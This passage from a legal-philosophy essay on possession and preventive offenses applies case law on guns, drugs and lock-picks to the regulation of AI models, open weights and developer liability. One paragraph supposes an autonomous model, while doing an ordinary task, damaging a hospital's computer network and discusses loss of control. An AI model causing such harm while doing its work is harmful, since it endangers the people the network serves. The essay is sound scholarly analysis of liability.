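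Ferzan finds this too narrow. Current law is already lenient, since an inmate who hands another inmate a knife, knowing what it is for, is not an accomplice unless he wants the stabbing to happen. *Indirect Crimes* takes a middle position on such cases. What other people are likely to do has at least some bearing on what we ought to do, so a person cannot ignore a predictable crime. But if the law punishes us for contributing to other people's crimes, our freedom to do valuable things depends on whether they obey the law, and the hobbyist would lose his lock picks because other people commit burglary.

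### Replies to the fairness objection

Defenders of possession offenses can say that broad rules are unavoidable. In Husak's example, some drivers who cross the median line on a curved highway know that the road is clear, and others are merely lucky. The police cannot reliably tell them apart, so the law forbids everyone to cross. Ferzan answers that this may justify the rule, but not punishing someone whom a court knows to be harmless. The defenders' reasoning would also support a lower standard of proof at trial, which would convict more guilty people but also more innocent ones.

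Antony Duff, who wrote the 2015 article with Marshall, offers a reply about endangerment that does not depend on convenience. A driver who breaks the speed limit because he judges that he can do so safely may be right, but he does not know it, so he takes an unjustified risk with other people's safety. Duff also calls it arrogant to claim a right to decide for oneself where nobody should trust their own judgment. In later work, he adds that citizens owe one another assurance that they are not dangerous.

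Ferzan's counterexamples are people who do know that their conduct is safe. An expert diver can tell that a "no diving" sign was not meant for her, and a driver at an empty junction at noon can see for miles in each direction. Even where Duff is right about the arrogance, a court that convicts someone of speeding should not punish him for disrespect, because that is not the offense charged.

Both seem right about different cases. Duff's reply is strong when a person cannot reliably judge the danger, and when a mistake would harm others. It is weak for the lock-picking hobbyist, who knows his own intentions better than any official and can keep his picks in a locked drawer. Duff himself does not favor broad possession offenses, and in *A Criminal Law for Citizens* he describes the spread of ancillary offenses, such as those in British terrorism law, as a subtle form of overcriminalization.

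Simester and von Hirsch add that drivers rely on each other to obey the limit, so a driver who ignores it endangers people who are counting on him to obey it. This argument gives little support to most possession offenses, because people don't rely on their neighbors not to own lock-picks.

In Lee's summary, the criminal lawyer Jeremy Horder gives a blunter reply. Preventive offenses respond to a threat, and he considers them justified if they prevent harm to which the conduct might contribute, even if the conduct is innocent in itself. Whether a given ban meets that standard depends on how much harm it prevents and what burdens it imposes, which one can estimate roughly with numbers.

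### When a ban is worth its cost

Suppose a legislature is considering a ban on a hacking tool. All the figures here are illustrative. Let *p* be the share of holders who would misuse the tool, *e* the share of that misuse the ban would stop, *H* the harm that each misuser would do, and *B* the loss to each innocent holder. With *N* holders, the ban prevents harm worth *N·p·e·H* and costs innocent holders *N·(1−p)·B*. *N* is on both sides, so it cancels, and the ban pays on this count if

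*p·e·H* > *(1−p)·B*

Suppose one holder in 10,000 would misuse the tool, the ban stops half of the misuse, and each misuser would do $10 million of damage. The ban then prevents an average of $500 of damage per holder, so a loss of $600 to each innocent holder outweighs that benefit. If each misuser would do $10 billion of damage, the ban prevents an average of $500,000 per holder, and the same $600 loss hardly matters.

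| Illustrative case | *p* | *e* | *H* | Harm prevented per holder | Worth a loss of $600 per innocent holder? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costly misuse | 1 in 10,000 | 0.5 | $10 million | $500 | No |
| Catastrophic misuse | 1 in 10,000 | 0.5 | $10 billion | $500,000 | Yes |
| Catastrophic but much rarer misuse | 1 in 10 million | 0.5 | $10 billion | $500 | No |
| Catastrophic misuse that the ban barely reduces | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0005 | $10 billion | $500 | No |

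Because *N* cancels, the fact that millions of innocent people own the thing is not an argument against a ban. With ten million holders, a ban in the first case would prevent $5 billion of harm and cost innocent holders about $6 billion. With ten thousand holders, the ratio would be the same, since the ban would prevent $5 million of harm and cost them about $6 million.

The last two rows of the table show the problem with arguing from the size of a catastrophe alone. A large *H* settles little if *p* is a guess, as it usually is for harms that have never happened. The value of *e* is also easy to overestimate, since people planning a serious crime are the least likely to obey a ban on the tools.

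The formula also omits some costs. Green faults Husak for not counting costs explicitly, and lists spending on police, courts and prisons, the burden on prisoners' families, and the loss of useful conduct that a broad law discourages. Some enforcement costs are fixed no matter how few people own the banned item, so *N* does not cancel for those costs. If only a few people own it, the whole cost of an inspectorate is spread over those few cases.

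Ashworth's objection still holds even when the ban does much more good than harm. Of every 10,000 holders, 9,999 would have harmed nobody. A holder whom the police charge at random is almost certainly one of them, and no value of *H* changes what he has done. This is why Simester and von Hirsch wanted something other than a weighing of harms against benefits. Husak makes the same complaint about punishing people whose conduct adds no risk, since the law then sacrifices their welfare for a greater good.

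The calculation supports taking the tool away better than it supports punishing its owner. In the catastrophic case, the state could pay every holder $600 for the tool and still come out $499,400 ahead per holder. Nobody would need a criminal record for having owned one. Some people would refuse to sell, and the state might have to punish them to make the scheme work, but they would have chosen to defy the law, which puts them closer to Duff's driver.

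A defender of the ban can argue that avoiding a $10 billion disaster justifies some unfairness, and many people would agree. But that argument doesn't show that the ban is fair, so a legislature still has reason to choose the least unfair version, with an intent requirement or lighter penalties where those would be enough.

### Harm through an AI model's users

The nearest AI equivalent of the lock-pick holder is someone who downloads an open-weight model that could help with a cyberattack and keeps it on a laptop. If a legislature made that a crime without requiring a harmful plan, every step of Ashworth's argument would apply. The holder has not attempted an attack and would have to make a further decision to carry one out. An offense of having the model while planning an attack would fall under Ashworth's intent exception.

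Most capability-based limits apply to developers, who are more like manufacturers than possessors. The harm comes from a user's choice, so the question is whether the developer is sufficiently involved in that choice. Under the core-function test, a general-purpose model is like a car, because nearly everything people do with it is lawful. A model trained solely to write ransomware would be closer to the flamethrower. Simester and von Hirsch would therefore reject a crime of releasing a powerful general-purpose model unless the developer intended the misuse.

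Husak's gun dealer makes the case less clear. The dealer knows that one buyer might commit a crime. If a company has ten million users and one in 10,000 would misuse its model, it should expect about a thousand misusers and can be practically certain of at least one. The number of holders doesn't affect the weighing of harms and benefits, but it does affect what the company knows. Carmakers know the same about their customers, however, and aren't considered criminals for it. A developer would be more blameworthy if it had specific knowledge, such as a test result showing that the model greatly helps novices work toward a biological weapon, and decided to release the model without safeguards.

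The capability-based limits on AI now in force seldom raise this problem, because a company that breaches them is liable for its own past failure to test, notify or report, not for what users might do.

Not every burden is a punishment. Green repeats Husak's example of a law against eating doughnuts. The freedom to eat doughnuts is a minor interest, so the state needs only a modest reason to tax or discourage them, but the interest in not being punished for eating one is much weightier. In *Applying Ultima Ratio*, Husak attributes the difference to the censure that punishment expresses, which people must deserve. A court order holding back a model's release need not express censure. The government should have to show that the order's benefits outweigh its burdens, and the calculation above is the right kind of test for that. A court would especially want to know *e*, since blocking one model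 stops little misuse if an equally capable one is free to download.

A European fine might still count as punishment on Husak's definition, but it would punish a company for neglecting a duty. The fairness objection applies fully to the suggestion, in the 2024 report for the State Department, that publishing a powerful model's weights might carry jail time, since a researcher who posted a model in good faith could go to prison because strangers might misuse it.

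### Harm through a model's own actions

Ashworth's argument assumes that a person stands between the thing and the harm. A lock-pick does nothing until somebody uses it, and that person ought to answer for the burglary. The European rules also cover loss of control over autonomous models, where this assumption can fail. If a model working on an ordinary task damages a hospital's computer network, there may be no human wrongdoer between the developer and the harm.

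The better comparison is then with things that are dangerous to keep. Husak remarks in a footnote that possessing radioactive material is harmful whatever the holder does with it, so an offense of possessing it is not merely a crime of risk. A model is somewhat different, because its weights do nothing until somebody runs them. But the person who runs the model may be doing nothing wrong and may have no idea what will follow. In that case, his choice to run it does not relieve the developer of responsibility in the way that a burglar's choice to break in relieves the maker of his tools.

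Even if a capable model makes choices of its own, they do not seem to be the fresh choices that Ashworth's argument needs. A fresh choice matters because the person who makes it can fairly be blamed for it. Courts do not convict models, and if the developer is not responsible, it is hard to see who would be.

Duff's reply is much stronger against an AI developer than against the hobbyist. A developer who says that its model is safe to run is judging a danger that experts cannot yet measure reliably, and a mistake would harm strangers. Such a developer resembles Duff's speeding driver far more than Ferzan's expert diver. But the developer of a small model whose limits others have already explored might know that it is harmless, and Duff's argument would not then justify restricting it.

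Husak's tests still apply, and the substantial-risk test is the hardest to meet. Training compute is too rough a stand-in for risk to meet it, so a legislature would need evidence about the particular models it means to restrict. With that evidence, a crime of knowingly running a dangerous model without precautions would resemble other endangerment crimes. It would punish what the developer did, and would be much easier to defend than a crime of possessing the model.

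### Securing model weights

Ashworth's exception for failing to safeguard a dangerous object closely matches one kind of AI rule. The EU requires providers of models with systemic risk to protect them against theft. A thief would have to choose to steal the weights and then choose to misuse them, but applying the rule does not require predicting either choice. A provider that leaves its model unprotected has already failed in its duty, like a gun owner who leaves the gun cabinet open.

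The provider also has the kind of link to the danger that Ashworth looked for, because it created the model, controls access to it, and must test what it can do. Its link is stronger than that of the squatter in the 1983 case, who started a fire by accident. Since the duty leaves the provider free to keep and use the model, it restricts liberty much less than a ban would. On Ashworth's principles, a legislature could probably go further than the EU has and make gross carelessness with the most dangerous weights a crime.

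The comparison with guns is weaker on two points. A gun is dangerous by its nature, and its owner knows that without a test. A model falls under the duty based on an estimate of how dangerous it is, so some providers will have to guard harmless models. That matters less for a regulatory duty than it would for a crime. A criminal offense should require that the developer knew, or had good reason to know, that the model was dangerous. It should also require only reasonable precautions, because a company that took them and still lost its model weights to a foreign intelligence service has not been careless.

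The other weak point is publication, since a developer that releases its weights for anyone to download has, in one sense, chosen not to secure them. A duty to safeguard weights need not forbid open-weight release, just as a duty to lock up one's guns does not forbid selling them, which the law deals with separately. The safeguarding exception does not settle whether outsiders may have a particular model, which depends on what the model can do and how many of them would misuse it. Until a legislature decides that nobody outside the company should have the model, a developer that publishes it has not failed to safeguard it.

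## Is possession an act or a status?

Ashworth objects that possession offenses punish people too early. The status objection is the stronger claim that some possessors, such as an heir who leaves an inherited lock-pick in the attic, have done nothing to punish. In *Is there an act requirement in the criminal law?*, Corrado states the principle behind this objection, which is that the state should punish people only for what they do, and not for being a certain sort of person unless that is up to them. Being short, for example, is not up to anyone.

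### Robinson and Powell

American constitutional law protects a small part of this principle. In *Robinson v. California* (1962), the Supreme Court struck down a state law that made it a crime to "be addicted to the use of narcotics." Los Angeles police had seen needle marks on Robinson's arms, though the officer who examined him the next morning found him neither drugged nor in withdrawal. Robinson denied ever using narcotics and blamed the marks on an allergy. The judge told jurors that they could convict him either for using drugs or for being an addict, and that an addict could be arrested at any time until he reformed.

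Justice Potter Stewart, writing for the Court, compared punishing addiction to making it a crime to be mentally ill or a leper. He wrote that a 90-day sentence was not harsh in itself, but that even one day in prison would be cruel and unusual punishment for the "crime" of having a common cold. In the same opinion, he wrote that a state may punish the unauthorized manufacture, sale, purchase or possession of narcotics. He didn't explain why having a drug is more of an act than having an addiction.

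The Supreme Court refused to extend *Robinson* in *Powell v. Texas* (1968). Leroy Powell, an alcoholic with a long record of arrests, had been fined $50 for being drunk in public, and argued that his disease compelled him. He lost five to four. Justice Thurgood Marshall, writing for four of the five, read *Robinson* as requiring only that the accused "has committed some act" that society has an interest in preventing, and Powell had done so by going out in public while drunk.

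Justice Hugo Black, who joined Marshall's opinion, gave two reasons why the criminal law requires an act. In his view, evidence of a tendency to commit crimes is unreliable and hard to rebut, so requiring an act gives some protection against false charges. An act also helps to distinguish people with fixed intentions from people who only daydream. A lock-pick in a drawer partly addresses the first concern, since the police can produce it in court. It does less to show whether its owner intends to use it. Somebody who buys a pick has at least taken a step, but the heir with the box in her attic may never have thought about burglary.

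Justice Byron White cast the fifth vote for a different reason. He thought that punishing an addict for using drugs amounts to punishing the addiction under another name, but he voted to uphold Powell's conviction because Powell had a home and nothing showed that he could not have drunk there. White also saw no point in arguing over whether "being drunk in public" is an act or a condition, since a man who walks into the street drunk is no different five minutes later. He preferred to ask whether voluntary acts brought the condition about, and whether those acts were close enough to it to justify punishment. No majority has adopted White's test, but it is a more useful guide to possession than Marshall's because it allows for differences in how people came to have a thing.

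According to Gardner (2008), in *Rethinking Robinson v. California in the Wake of Jones v. Los Angeles*, lawyers for nearly forty years took *Robinson* to require only that the state prove a criminal act. *Can we punish for the acts of addiction?* argued that the decision should also protect addicts who possess the drug they depend on, but most state courts had already refused to extend it that far.

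The Supreme Court's *City of Grants Pass v. Johnson* (2024) ruled out most of what remained of this constitutional argument. Homeless people had challenged an Oregon city's ban on camping on public property. Justice Neil Gorsuch's majority opinion held that the ban punished conduct, because it applied equally to a backpacker on vacation or a student protester. He added that the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishments mainly limits the kind of punishment, not what a state may make criminal, and that the Court had never again used it as it did in *Robinson*. The justices did not overrule *Robinson*, as the ABA Journal's *Supreme Court upholds ban on sleeping in public* pointed out, but a challenge to an ordinary possession offense on this ground would almost certainly fail. Dubber had written in 2001 that possession offenses, unlike the old vagrancy laws, had so far escaped constitutional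 attack.

### The standard answer

Most defenders of possession offenses say possession consists of something the holder did or failed to do. Pennsylvania's code, reproduced in FindLaw's *Requirement of voluntary act*, follows the *Model Penal Code* in treating both as acts. Buying a lock-pick is an act. Keeping one that turned up in a coat lining is a failure to act, which the criminal law sometimes punishes, as when a parent fails to feed a child.

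Philosophers of action have made it harder to say that possession is simply an act. In *Act and Crime*, Moore (1993) defends the view that actions are bodily movements caused by the will. On that definition, having a pick in the attic is not an action. A defender of possession offenses can then point only to buying the pick, which is an action, or failing to throw it away, which is an omission. *In Defense of Criminal Possession* (2016) accepts that possession is a status and relies on omissions to reconcile it with the act requirement.

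Husak would give up the act requirement. In *Rethinking the Act Requirement* (2007), he observed that American commentators expressed no reservations about it, though a handful of British ones, including Duff and Simester, were more skeptical. *Does Criminal Liability Require an Act?* (Husak 1998) argues that the usual reasons for requiring an act support requiring control instead. On this view, liability for the pick in the attic depends on whether the heir could have got rid of it. The proposal does not fit every part of existing law, since courts in several countries convict extremely drunk offenders who had lost control of their actions. But it suits possession well, and explains why a person should not be liable for a pick that a stranger slipped into her bag a moment ago.

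The standard answer works for most people whom the police find with drugs, guns or burglars' tools, because most of them bought the item or accepted it knowing what it was. It is weak when the holder did nothing wrong in getting the item and the charge depends entirely on keeping it.

One weakness is that a failure to act is normally a crime only if the law imposed a duty to act. Pennsylvania's code includes this rule in the subsection just before the one on possession. A statute that bans lock-picks does not usually tell anyone who has one to destroy it or hand it in. Because the code calls possession an act, prosecutors do not have to identify such a duty, and legislators do not have to decide how people should comply or how long they should have. A court can infer from the ban a duty to get rid of the thing, but only by assuming that keeping it is wrong, which the critic disputes.

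The omission argument is also hard to reconcile with *Robinson*. If failing to end a condition is enough for guilt, California could have said that it was punishing addicts for failing to seek treatment. Black pointed out in *Powell* that *Robinson* protected even people who had become addicted voluntarily, and that most people can avoid a cold or quickly recover from one. So avoidability alone can't explain why a state may punish having a gun but not having a cold. Husak's and White's ideas suggest a better explanation, that the difference is one of degree. A person can usually hand in a gun in an afternoon, while ending an addiction may take years and may not succeed. A possession offense therefore comes closer to punishing a status when the thing is harder to give up, and when the person made the choice that led to having it longer ago.

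### Bans on a class of persons

Some possession offenses, such as the federal gun ban for felons, apply only to people with a particular status. The most important recent ruling on such a ban is the Supreme Court's *United States v. Hemani*, decided on 18 June 2026.

Ali Hemani, a citizen of the United States and Pakistan, lived with his parents near Dallas and had a stable job. In 2022, federal agents who suspected the family of terrorism-related activities searched the home. Hemani surrendered a gun, showed the agents some marijuana, and told them he used it about every other day. They also found cocaine in his parents' closet, which he said was his but that he had not used any recently. More than six months later, prosecutors charged him only with violating 18 U.S.C. 922(g)(3), which bars an "unlawful user" of a controlled substance from possessing a gun. The charge had nothing to do with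 terrorism or cocaine. A conviction carries up to 15 years in prison and a lifetime ban on having guns.

The government conceded that "unlawful user" covers only regular users. But on its reading, anyone who regularly took any amount of any federally controlled drug, other than as prescribed, immediately lost the right to have a gun and regained it only on stopping. The kind of drug, its effect on the person, and how safely he kept the gun did not matter. The majority noted that this would cover a student who regularly borrows a friend's Adderall before exams. Prosecutors did not claim that Hemani was an addict, that drugs had ever made him dangerous, or that he had done anything with the gun except keep it at home.

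All nine justices ruled for Hemani. Gorsuch wrote for seven of them and applied the Court's test for gun laws, which requires the government to show that a restriction fits the country's historical tradition of regulating firearms. The government compared the restriction to old laws against "habitual drunkards," and the majority found that the comparison failed in every respect the government had raised.

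The old laws covered a different kind of person. A habitual drunkard was someone whose drinking left him unable to manage his own affairs, not someone who drank regularly. John Adams had hard cider with breakfast, and nobody thought the drunkard laws applied to him. The laws also had different aims. Vagrancy laws mostly targeted people who did not work, and commitment laws protected drunkards from themselves and their families from ruin. A third group of laws, which made people post bonds for good behavior, dealt with scandal. Dixon (2026), in *Case Summary*, distinguishes those bonds from the bonds against violence that the Court relied on in 2024 when it upheld a gun ban for people under certain domestic violence restraining orders.

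Under the old laws, officials also normally had to hold some kind of hearing before they took away a drunkard's liberty. The modern ban applied automatically, and a user could have a trial only after the government charged him with breaking it.

The majority also doubted that the ban picked out dangerous people. Congress designed the federal drug schedules to protect health in general, and officials can add a drug for reasons unrelated to violence. The government had told prosecutors to be lenient with marijuana users and had moved some marijuana products to a less restrictive schedule. Gorsuch wrote that this left it poorly placed to call millions of regular users unusually dangerous. He found these problems fatal together but did not say that any one would have been enough alone.

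The justices who wrote separately agreed on the result but on little else. Justice Clarence Thomas joined the majority but thought that Congress probably had no power to pass the ban, because keeping a gun at home is not interstate commerce. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, with Justice Sonia Sotomayor, also joined, but wanted the Court to drop the historical test and ask how well a gun law serves its purpose and how heavily it burdens the right. Among her evidence against the historical test was a dispute over the ban on felons having guns, which one appeals court had refused to apply to a man convicted of not paying child support, while others upheld it for every felon. Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Justice Elena Kagan, did not join the majority's opinion and would have said only that the old drunkard laws were too different from a ban on gun possession by someone like Hemani, about whose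 habits the government had proved almost nothing.

The Court did not rule on addicts, people who are intoxicated while they have a gun, or felons. The government may still be able to prosecute a user if it proves that his drug use makes him dangerous, or that a particular drug makes all its users dangerous. Congress may also be able to ban gun possession by users of drugs that carry a special risk. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Federal Gun Ban Unconstitutional as Applied to Marijuana User* (2026) lists such a narrower statute among the options, as well as leaving the remaining questions to the lower courts.

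Hemani won because the Second Amendment protected his right to have the gun. The decision does not extend *Robinson*, which none of the opinions cites, and it does not hold that possession is a status or that the state may not punish a status. A marijuana user prosecuted by a state for having lock-picks could not rely on *Hemani*.

Critics of class bans can still use its reasoning when arguing to legislators. Three of the majority's complaints are not specific to guns: the ban assumed that everyone in the class was dangerous, borrowed its definition of the class from a law with other purposes, and took effect without any hearing.

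### Which AI holders have acted

To test these distinctions on rules about AI models, the most helpful question to ask about each holder is White's: did voluntary acts bring about the forbidden condition, and how close were those acts to it?

A company that trains a powerful model on purpose has plainly acted. Its staff chose the data, paid for the computing and ran the training, often for months. If a legislature made it a crime to train such a model without permission, the status objection would not arise, because training is conduct. A ban on keeping the model afterwards would also rest on recent, deliberate choices, so the company could not say that the law punished it for a condition. It might still object on other grounds, including that it has harmed nobody.

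A company that crosses a threshold unexpectedly has usually acted too. Under a compute threshold, it decides on each round of training and can count the operations as it goes. Under a capability threshold, it may not expect what the finished model can do, but it still chose to train the model. Its complaint is that it did not know, which is an objection about fault rather than about whether it acted.

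The status objection is stronger when someone outside the company causes a model's unexpected capability. Suppose a company keeps an old model on its servers, and somebody elsewhere publishes free software that makes the model much better at breaking into computer networks. The model may now exceed a capability limit although nobody at the company has touched it. A rule that made the company guilty at that moment would punish a condition that others created. The objection loses its force once the company learns of the change and has had time to respond. White said that a state could convict a person with smallpox for going out in the street, though not for being ill. Similarly, the law could fairly punish the company for continuing to offer the model to customers after it knew.

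The EU's two-week deadline for notifying the Commission already gives companies some time to act. A duty to report within a stated time is a much clearer basis for liability than a duty of disposal that a court has to infer from a ban.

The objection is strongest for someone who downloaded weights before a rule existed. A student might download an open-weight model for a class project, only for a legislature to ban private copies two years later. Downloading the model was an act, but it was lawful, and the US Constitution bars legislatures from criminalizing it retroactively. Any charge would therefore have to rest on her failure to delete the file, which she may not have opened since the class ended.

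Her failure can still be a fair basis for punishment if she knew what the law required. In *Lambert v. California* (1957), which Marshall's opinion in *Powell* cites, the Court held that a state could not punish a person for failing to do something if she did not know of the duty and the state had taken no reasonable steps to tell her. A ban on existing copies would need publicity, a grace period and a clear account of what counts as getting rid of a model. With those in place, the student is easier to blame than the owner of a newly banned gun, because deleting a file takes seconds and she loses nothing if she has stopped using the model. Deletion is harder for a researcher who has built years of work on the model, and for anyone whose backups contain copies she has forgotten.

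Deletion is also hard to prove. A gun owner who hands in a weapon can get a receipt, but a person who deletes a model has only her word that no other copy exists. That is a reason to make the prosecution prove that she knowingly kept a copy after the deadline, rather than treat an old download record as proof.

Rules that exclude people by nationality or affiliation raise a different problem. Two researchers in one laboratory might open the same model, and only one of them would break the law. Export controls, which the Commerce Department used against two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, can depend on nationality. Opening the model is an act, so *Robinson* would not help the excluded researcher. Her complaint is that the law makes her act a crime because of her nationality or affiliation, though the same act is harmless when her colleague does it.

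That complaint is stronger for nationality than for affiliation. Most people do not choose their nationality, and changing it can take years, so it is close to Corrado's example of being short. Someone who works for a sanctioned military laboratory can resign, and her job may be some evidence of what she would do with the model. Neither nationality nor affiliation shows that a particular person is dangerous. The majority's complaints in *Hemani* apply here as policy arguments, especially if officials take the list of excluded countries from a trade or diplomatic dispute.

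The objection is most serious when a person's status changes while she already has the model. A researcher might download it lawfully before her government puts her university on a restricted list. She would then become an offender without doing anything, because possession and exclusion are both conditions rather than acts, and someone else decided to exclude her. A fair rule would notify her individually, let her contest the exclusion before it takes effect, and give her time to delete the model or hand it over.

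## Holders who do not know what they have

A researcher whose university goes on a restricted list may also have the simpler excuse that nobody told her. Excuses based on ignorance differ in what the holder did not know. A man stopped with a gun in his bag may not know it is there, or he may have seen it and taken it for a toy. He may know it is a gun but not that it fires automatically, which is what makes it illegal. Or he may know exactly what the gun is but not that the law forbids having it.

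Courts rarely accept ignorance of the law. Whether the other excuses succeed depends on the country and the item possessed. They matter for AI because a developer knows it has a model but may be wrong about what the model can do, and someone who downloads a model usually knows even less.

### A box said to hold scent

The leading English case on unknown contents is *Warner v Metropolitan Police Commissioner* (1968), decided by the House of Lords. In November 1966, a police officer stopped Reginald Warner's van and found one box of scent bottles and another containing 20,000 amphetamine tablets. Warner said he regularly collected scent from a man called Bill at a café. He said the café's owner had told him there was a parcel from Bill under the counter, and that he had found two and assumed both contained scent. The trial judge told jurors that control of the box of tablets was enough for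 guilt, and that Warner's ignorance of the contents could only reduce his sentence. They convicted him, and he received two years in prison.

Four of the five Law Lords agreed that the prosecution did not have to prove a guilty mind. But three thought it had to prove that Warner possessed the tablets as well as the box, because people do not possess things they do not know exist. On their approach, someone who accepts a parcel normally accepts what is in it. He can escape conviction if the evidence suggests that he was completely mistaken about what kind of thing it contained and would have refused it had he known, but not if he suspected something was wrong and did not check, or was free to open the parcel and did not do so at the first opportunity.

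A mistake about the quality of the contents does not help the holder either. A man who knows he is carrying tablets possesses them even if he believes they are aspirin. The three judges still upheld Warner's conviction, because they thought a properly instructed jury would have had to find him guilty.

Lord Reid, who dissented on the guilty mind, showed how hard it is to apply such distinctions. He imagined an innkeeper who unknowingly accepts drugs from a guest for safekeeping. They might be in a locked box whose contents the guest doesn't mention, in a locked box the guest says holds jewelry, or in a secret recess of an antique trinket. Lord Reid thought it irrational to convict the innkeeper in some of these cases and not others. He would have required proof that the accused knew he had a prohibited drug, but would have let a jury convict someone who suspected the truth and deliberately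 shut his eyes to it.

Parliament later gave drug defendants a defense based on ignorance in the Misuse of Drugs Act 1971. English gun law developed differently.

### A flashlight that was a stun gun

In *Regina v Hussain*, the court upheld a conviction for having a firearm without a certificate because the defendant knew he had the article, although he did not know it was a firearm. The buyer in *R v Howells* thought his revolver was an antique from the 1860s or 1870s, which would have needed no license. It was a modern fake, and his honest belief was no defense. Ashworth (2010), in *Should Strict Criminal Liability Be Removed from All Imprisonable Offences?*, gives the example of two men, Deyemi and Edwards, who were also guilty when their large flashlight turned out to be a stun gun. Liability depends only on whether the defendant possessed the object and whether the object is prohibited,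 so the quality of the disguise makes no difference.

Zahid, who had 38 expanding bullets at home, tried to rely on the reasoning in *Warner*. According to Casemine's *Zahid v. R*, a summary of the 2010 judgment, he said he had found a package outside his home and believed it held bolts or screws left by workmen. The Court of Appeal refused to extend the *Warner* approach to guns and ammunition. It saw no difference in principle between a man who does not know what is in a package and a man who wrongly thinks he knows.

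The breadth of the law makes such mistakes more likely. In *Firearms and the Law*, a paper for the Law Commission, Fortson (2015) explains that the statutory word "firearm" also covers stun guns, pepper sprays and some parts of guns. Someone who buys a pepper spray abroad may know what it does but not suspect that English law treats it as a firearm. This is a mistake of law, which does not excuse her.

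The US Supreme Court went the other way in *Staples v. United States* (1994). Someone had fitted Harold Staples's AR-15, a civilian rifle, with parts from a military M-16. Federal law made it a felony to possess an unregistered gun that could fire automatically, with a penalty of up to ten years in prison. Staples said the rifle had never fired automatically while he had it and that he did not know it could. The Court held that prosecutors had to prove he knew about the feature that brought the gun under the statute. Justice Clarence Thomas reasoned that many Americans lawfully own guns, so having one does not warn people that they may be breaking the law, the way having a hand grenade would.

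*Rehaif v. United States* (2019) applied similar reasoning to laws that bar certain classes of people from having guns. Hamid Rehaif came to the United States on a student visa and lost his immigration status after his university dismissed him for poor grades. He later fired guns at a shooting range and was charged with having a gun while unlawfully in the country. The Court held that prosecutors had to prove he knew both that he had a gun and that he was in the barred class. Justice Stephen Breyer gave the example of someone brought to the country illegally as a small child who had never learned of it. In *Greer v. United States* (2021), the Court observed that most felons know they are felons, so the rule helps few defendants charged under the felon ban. The rule protects people who don't know their own legal status, but a defendant who knew his status and had never heard of the gun ban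 would still be guilty.

A researcher barred from using a model because her university is on a list would be in Rehaif's position if nobody had told her about the listing. Under *Rehaif*'s reasoning, the prosecution would have to show that she knew her university was listed, but not that she knew this made her use of the model a crime.

### Making the accused prove ignorance

Legislatures can take a middle course between strict liability and full proof of knowledge by giving the accused a defense that he must prove. The Court of Appeal's decision in *Williams v R* (2012) illustrates how this affects a person who says he did not know about a hidden feature.

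Orette Williams bought a "Blow Crazy", a Turkish imitation submachine gun that fired blanks. Possessing an imitation gun is not normally a crime in England, but possessing one that its owner could readily convert to fire bullets is. When armed police raided the flat where he was staying, Williams took them for robbers and fired blanks from behind the door. The prosecution's forensic scientist testified that he did not know the gun was convertible until he took it apart, breaking two pieces of the casing, and found a working gun inside. He then searched the internet for three to four hours and found instructions for dismantling the gun, but nothing that suggested converting it.

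The statute allows a defense if the accused can "show" that he did not know, and had no reason to suspect, that the gun was readily convertible. The trial judge told the jury that Williams had to prove this on the balance of probabilities. The jury convicted him, and he received five years.

English lawyers call this a *legal* burden. An *evidential* burden requires the accused only to produce enough evidence to raise the issue. Once he does, the prosecution must disprove his account beyond reasonable doubt. Jurors who think there is a 45% chance that the holder is telling the truth must acquit him if he has only an evidential burden, but if he has a legal burden they must convict him, even though they think he may well be innocent.

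The Court of Appeal accepted that the legal burden intruded on the presumption of innocence but found it justified. It reasoned that convertible guns are dangerous, the maximum sentence was ten years rather than life, and Williams knew better than anyone where he got the gun and what he had thought about it. In the earlier case of *Lambert*, the House of Lords had read the 1971 drug defense as imposing only an evidential burden, for an offense that carried life imprisonment.

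The result may have been less harsh than it looks, because Williams had bought and sold several deactivated guns and had refused to explain the Blow Crazy to the police when they asked about converting firearms. Still, it is uncomfortable to ask a man to prove he had no reason to suspect something that a firearms expert did not suspect either.

The court's argument about who has the evidence is stronger for some facts than for others. In a trademark case that the court quoted, Lord Nicholls thought it relevant whether the accused could readily prove the facts from his own knowledge. Williams could describe the sale. An AI developer can likewise use its test records to show how it looked for a dangerous ability. But it cannot readily prove that the model lacks the ability, because there may be no one who knows. A legislature that wants to reverse the burden for developers should make them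 prove that they tested carefully, not that the model lacks the ability.

### Brief possession and long sentences

A related excuse is that the holder never wanted the thing or meant to keep it only briefly. Stuart Jenkins argued this in the High Court in *Jenkins v Director of Public Prosecutions & Anor* (2020). By his account, a passenger produced a stun gun in his car about ten minutes before police stopped them. He told her to "get that thing away from me", and she put it in the glove compartment. The court upheld his conviction, reasoning that he could have made her leave the car or left it himself, but drove on knowing the gun was there.

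Someone who finds a gun and takes it to the police is in a similar position. In *R v Gregory* (2011), the Court of Appeal heard the case of a man who said he had found a sawn-off shotgun in a wood and was on his way to hand it in. The judges pointed out that, even on his own account, he had at first meant to keep it. They suggested that a defense of necessity might protect someone who disarms a gunman in a school, but declined to rule on it. English drug law gives finders more help. The 1971 Act protects people who take a drug to destroy it or hand it over, if they act promptly. In 2000, a federal appeals court in Washington recognized a similar defense for guns, in the case of a deliveryman who said he had picked up a gun near a school to give it to a police officer.

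Courts that refuse such defenses often rely on the judge to pass a light sentence. Parliament largely removed that option for many prohibited weapons by setting a five-year minimum, unless the circumstances are exceptional. The Justice Gap's *Minimum sentences, minimum justice* describes people who received five years under this rule. Gary Wood had inherited a shotgun from his grandfather and kept it in his loft. Ms. Ocran, a single mother, came home from looking after her sick mother, found guns that somebody else had hidden under her wardrobe, and did not tell the police. Both knew what they had by the time the police arrived, but neither was accused of planning to use it.

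Sentences also vary. The Law Society of Scotland's *Five year sentence upheld for possessing £12 disguised stun gun* (2017) reported on a man who bought a stun gun out of curiosity, tested it on himself and left it in a rucksack for two years. He got the full five years. In Crimeline's *Jack O'Shea [2019] EWCA Crim 1296*, a man who kept a similar device at home for protection got two years because the judge found his circumstances exceptional. On these facts it is hard to see why the first man deserved more than twice the sentence of the second.

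### The argument for strict liability and the reply

English judges have defended strict liability for guns since *Bradish*, a 1990 case that *Williams* quotes at length. They argued that guns are so dangerous that they must be tightly controlled, and that if ignorance were a defense, an accused person could too easily pretend not to have recognized what he had. On the *Bradish* view, even making him prove his ignorance would leave too much room for evasion, and protecting the public outweighs the risk to an innocent holder.

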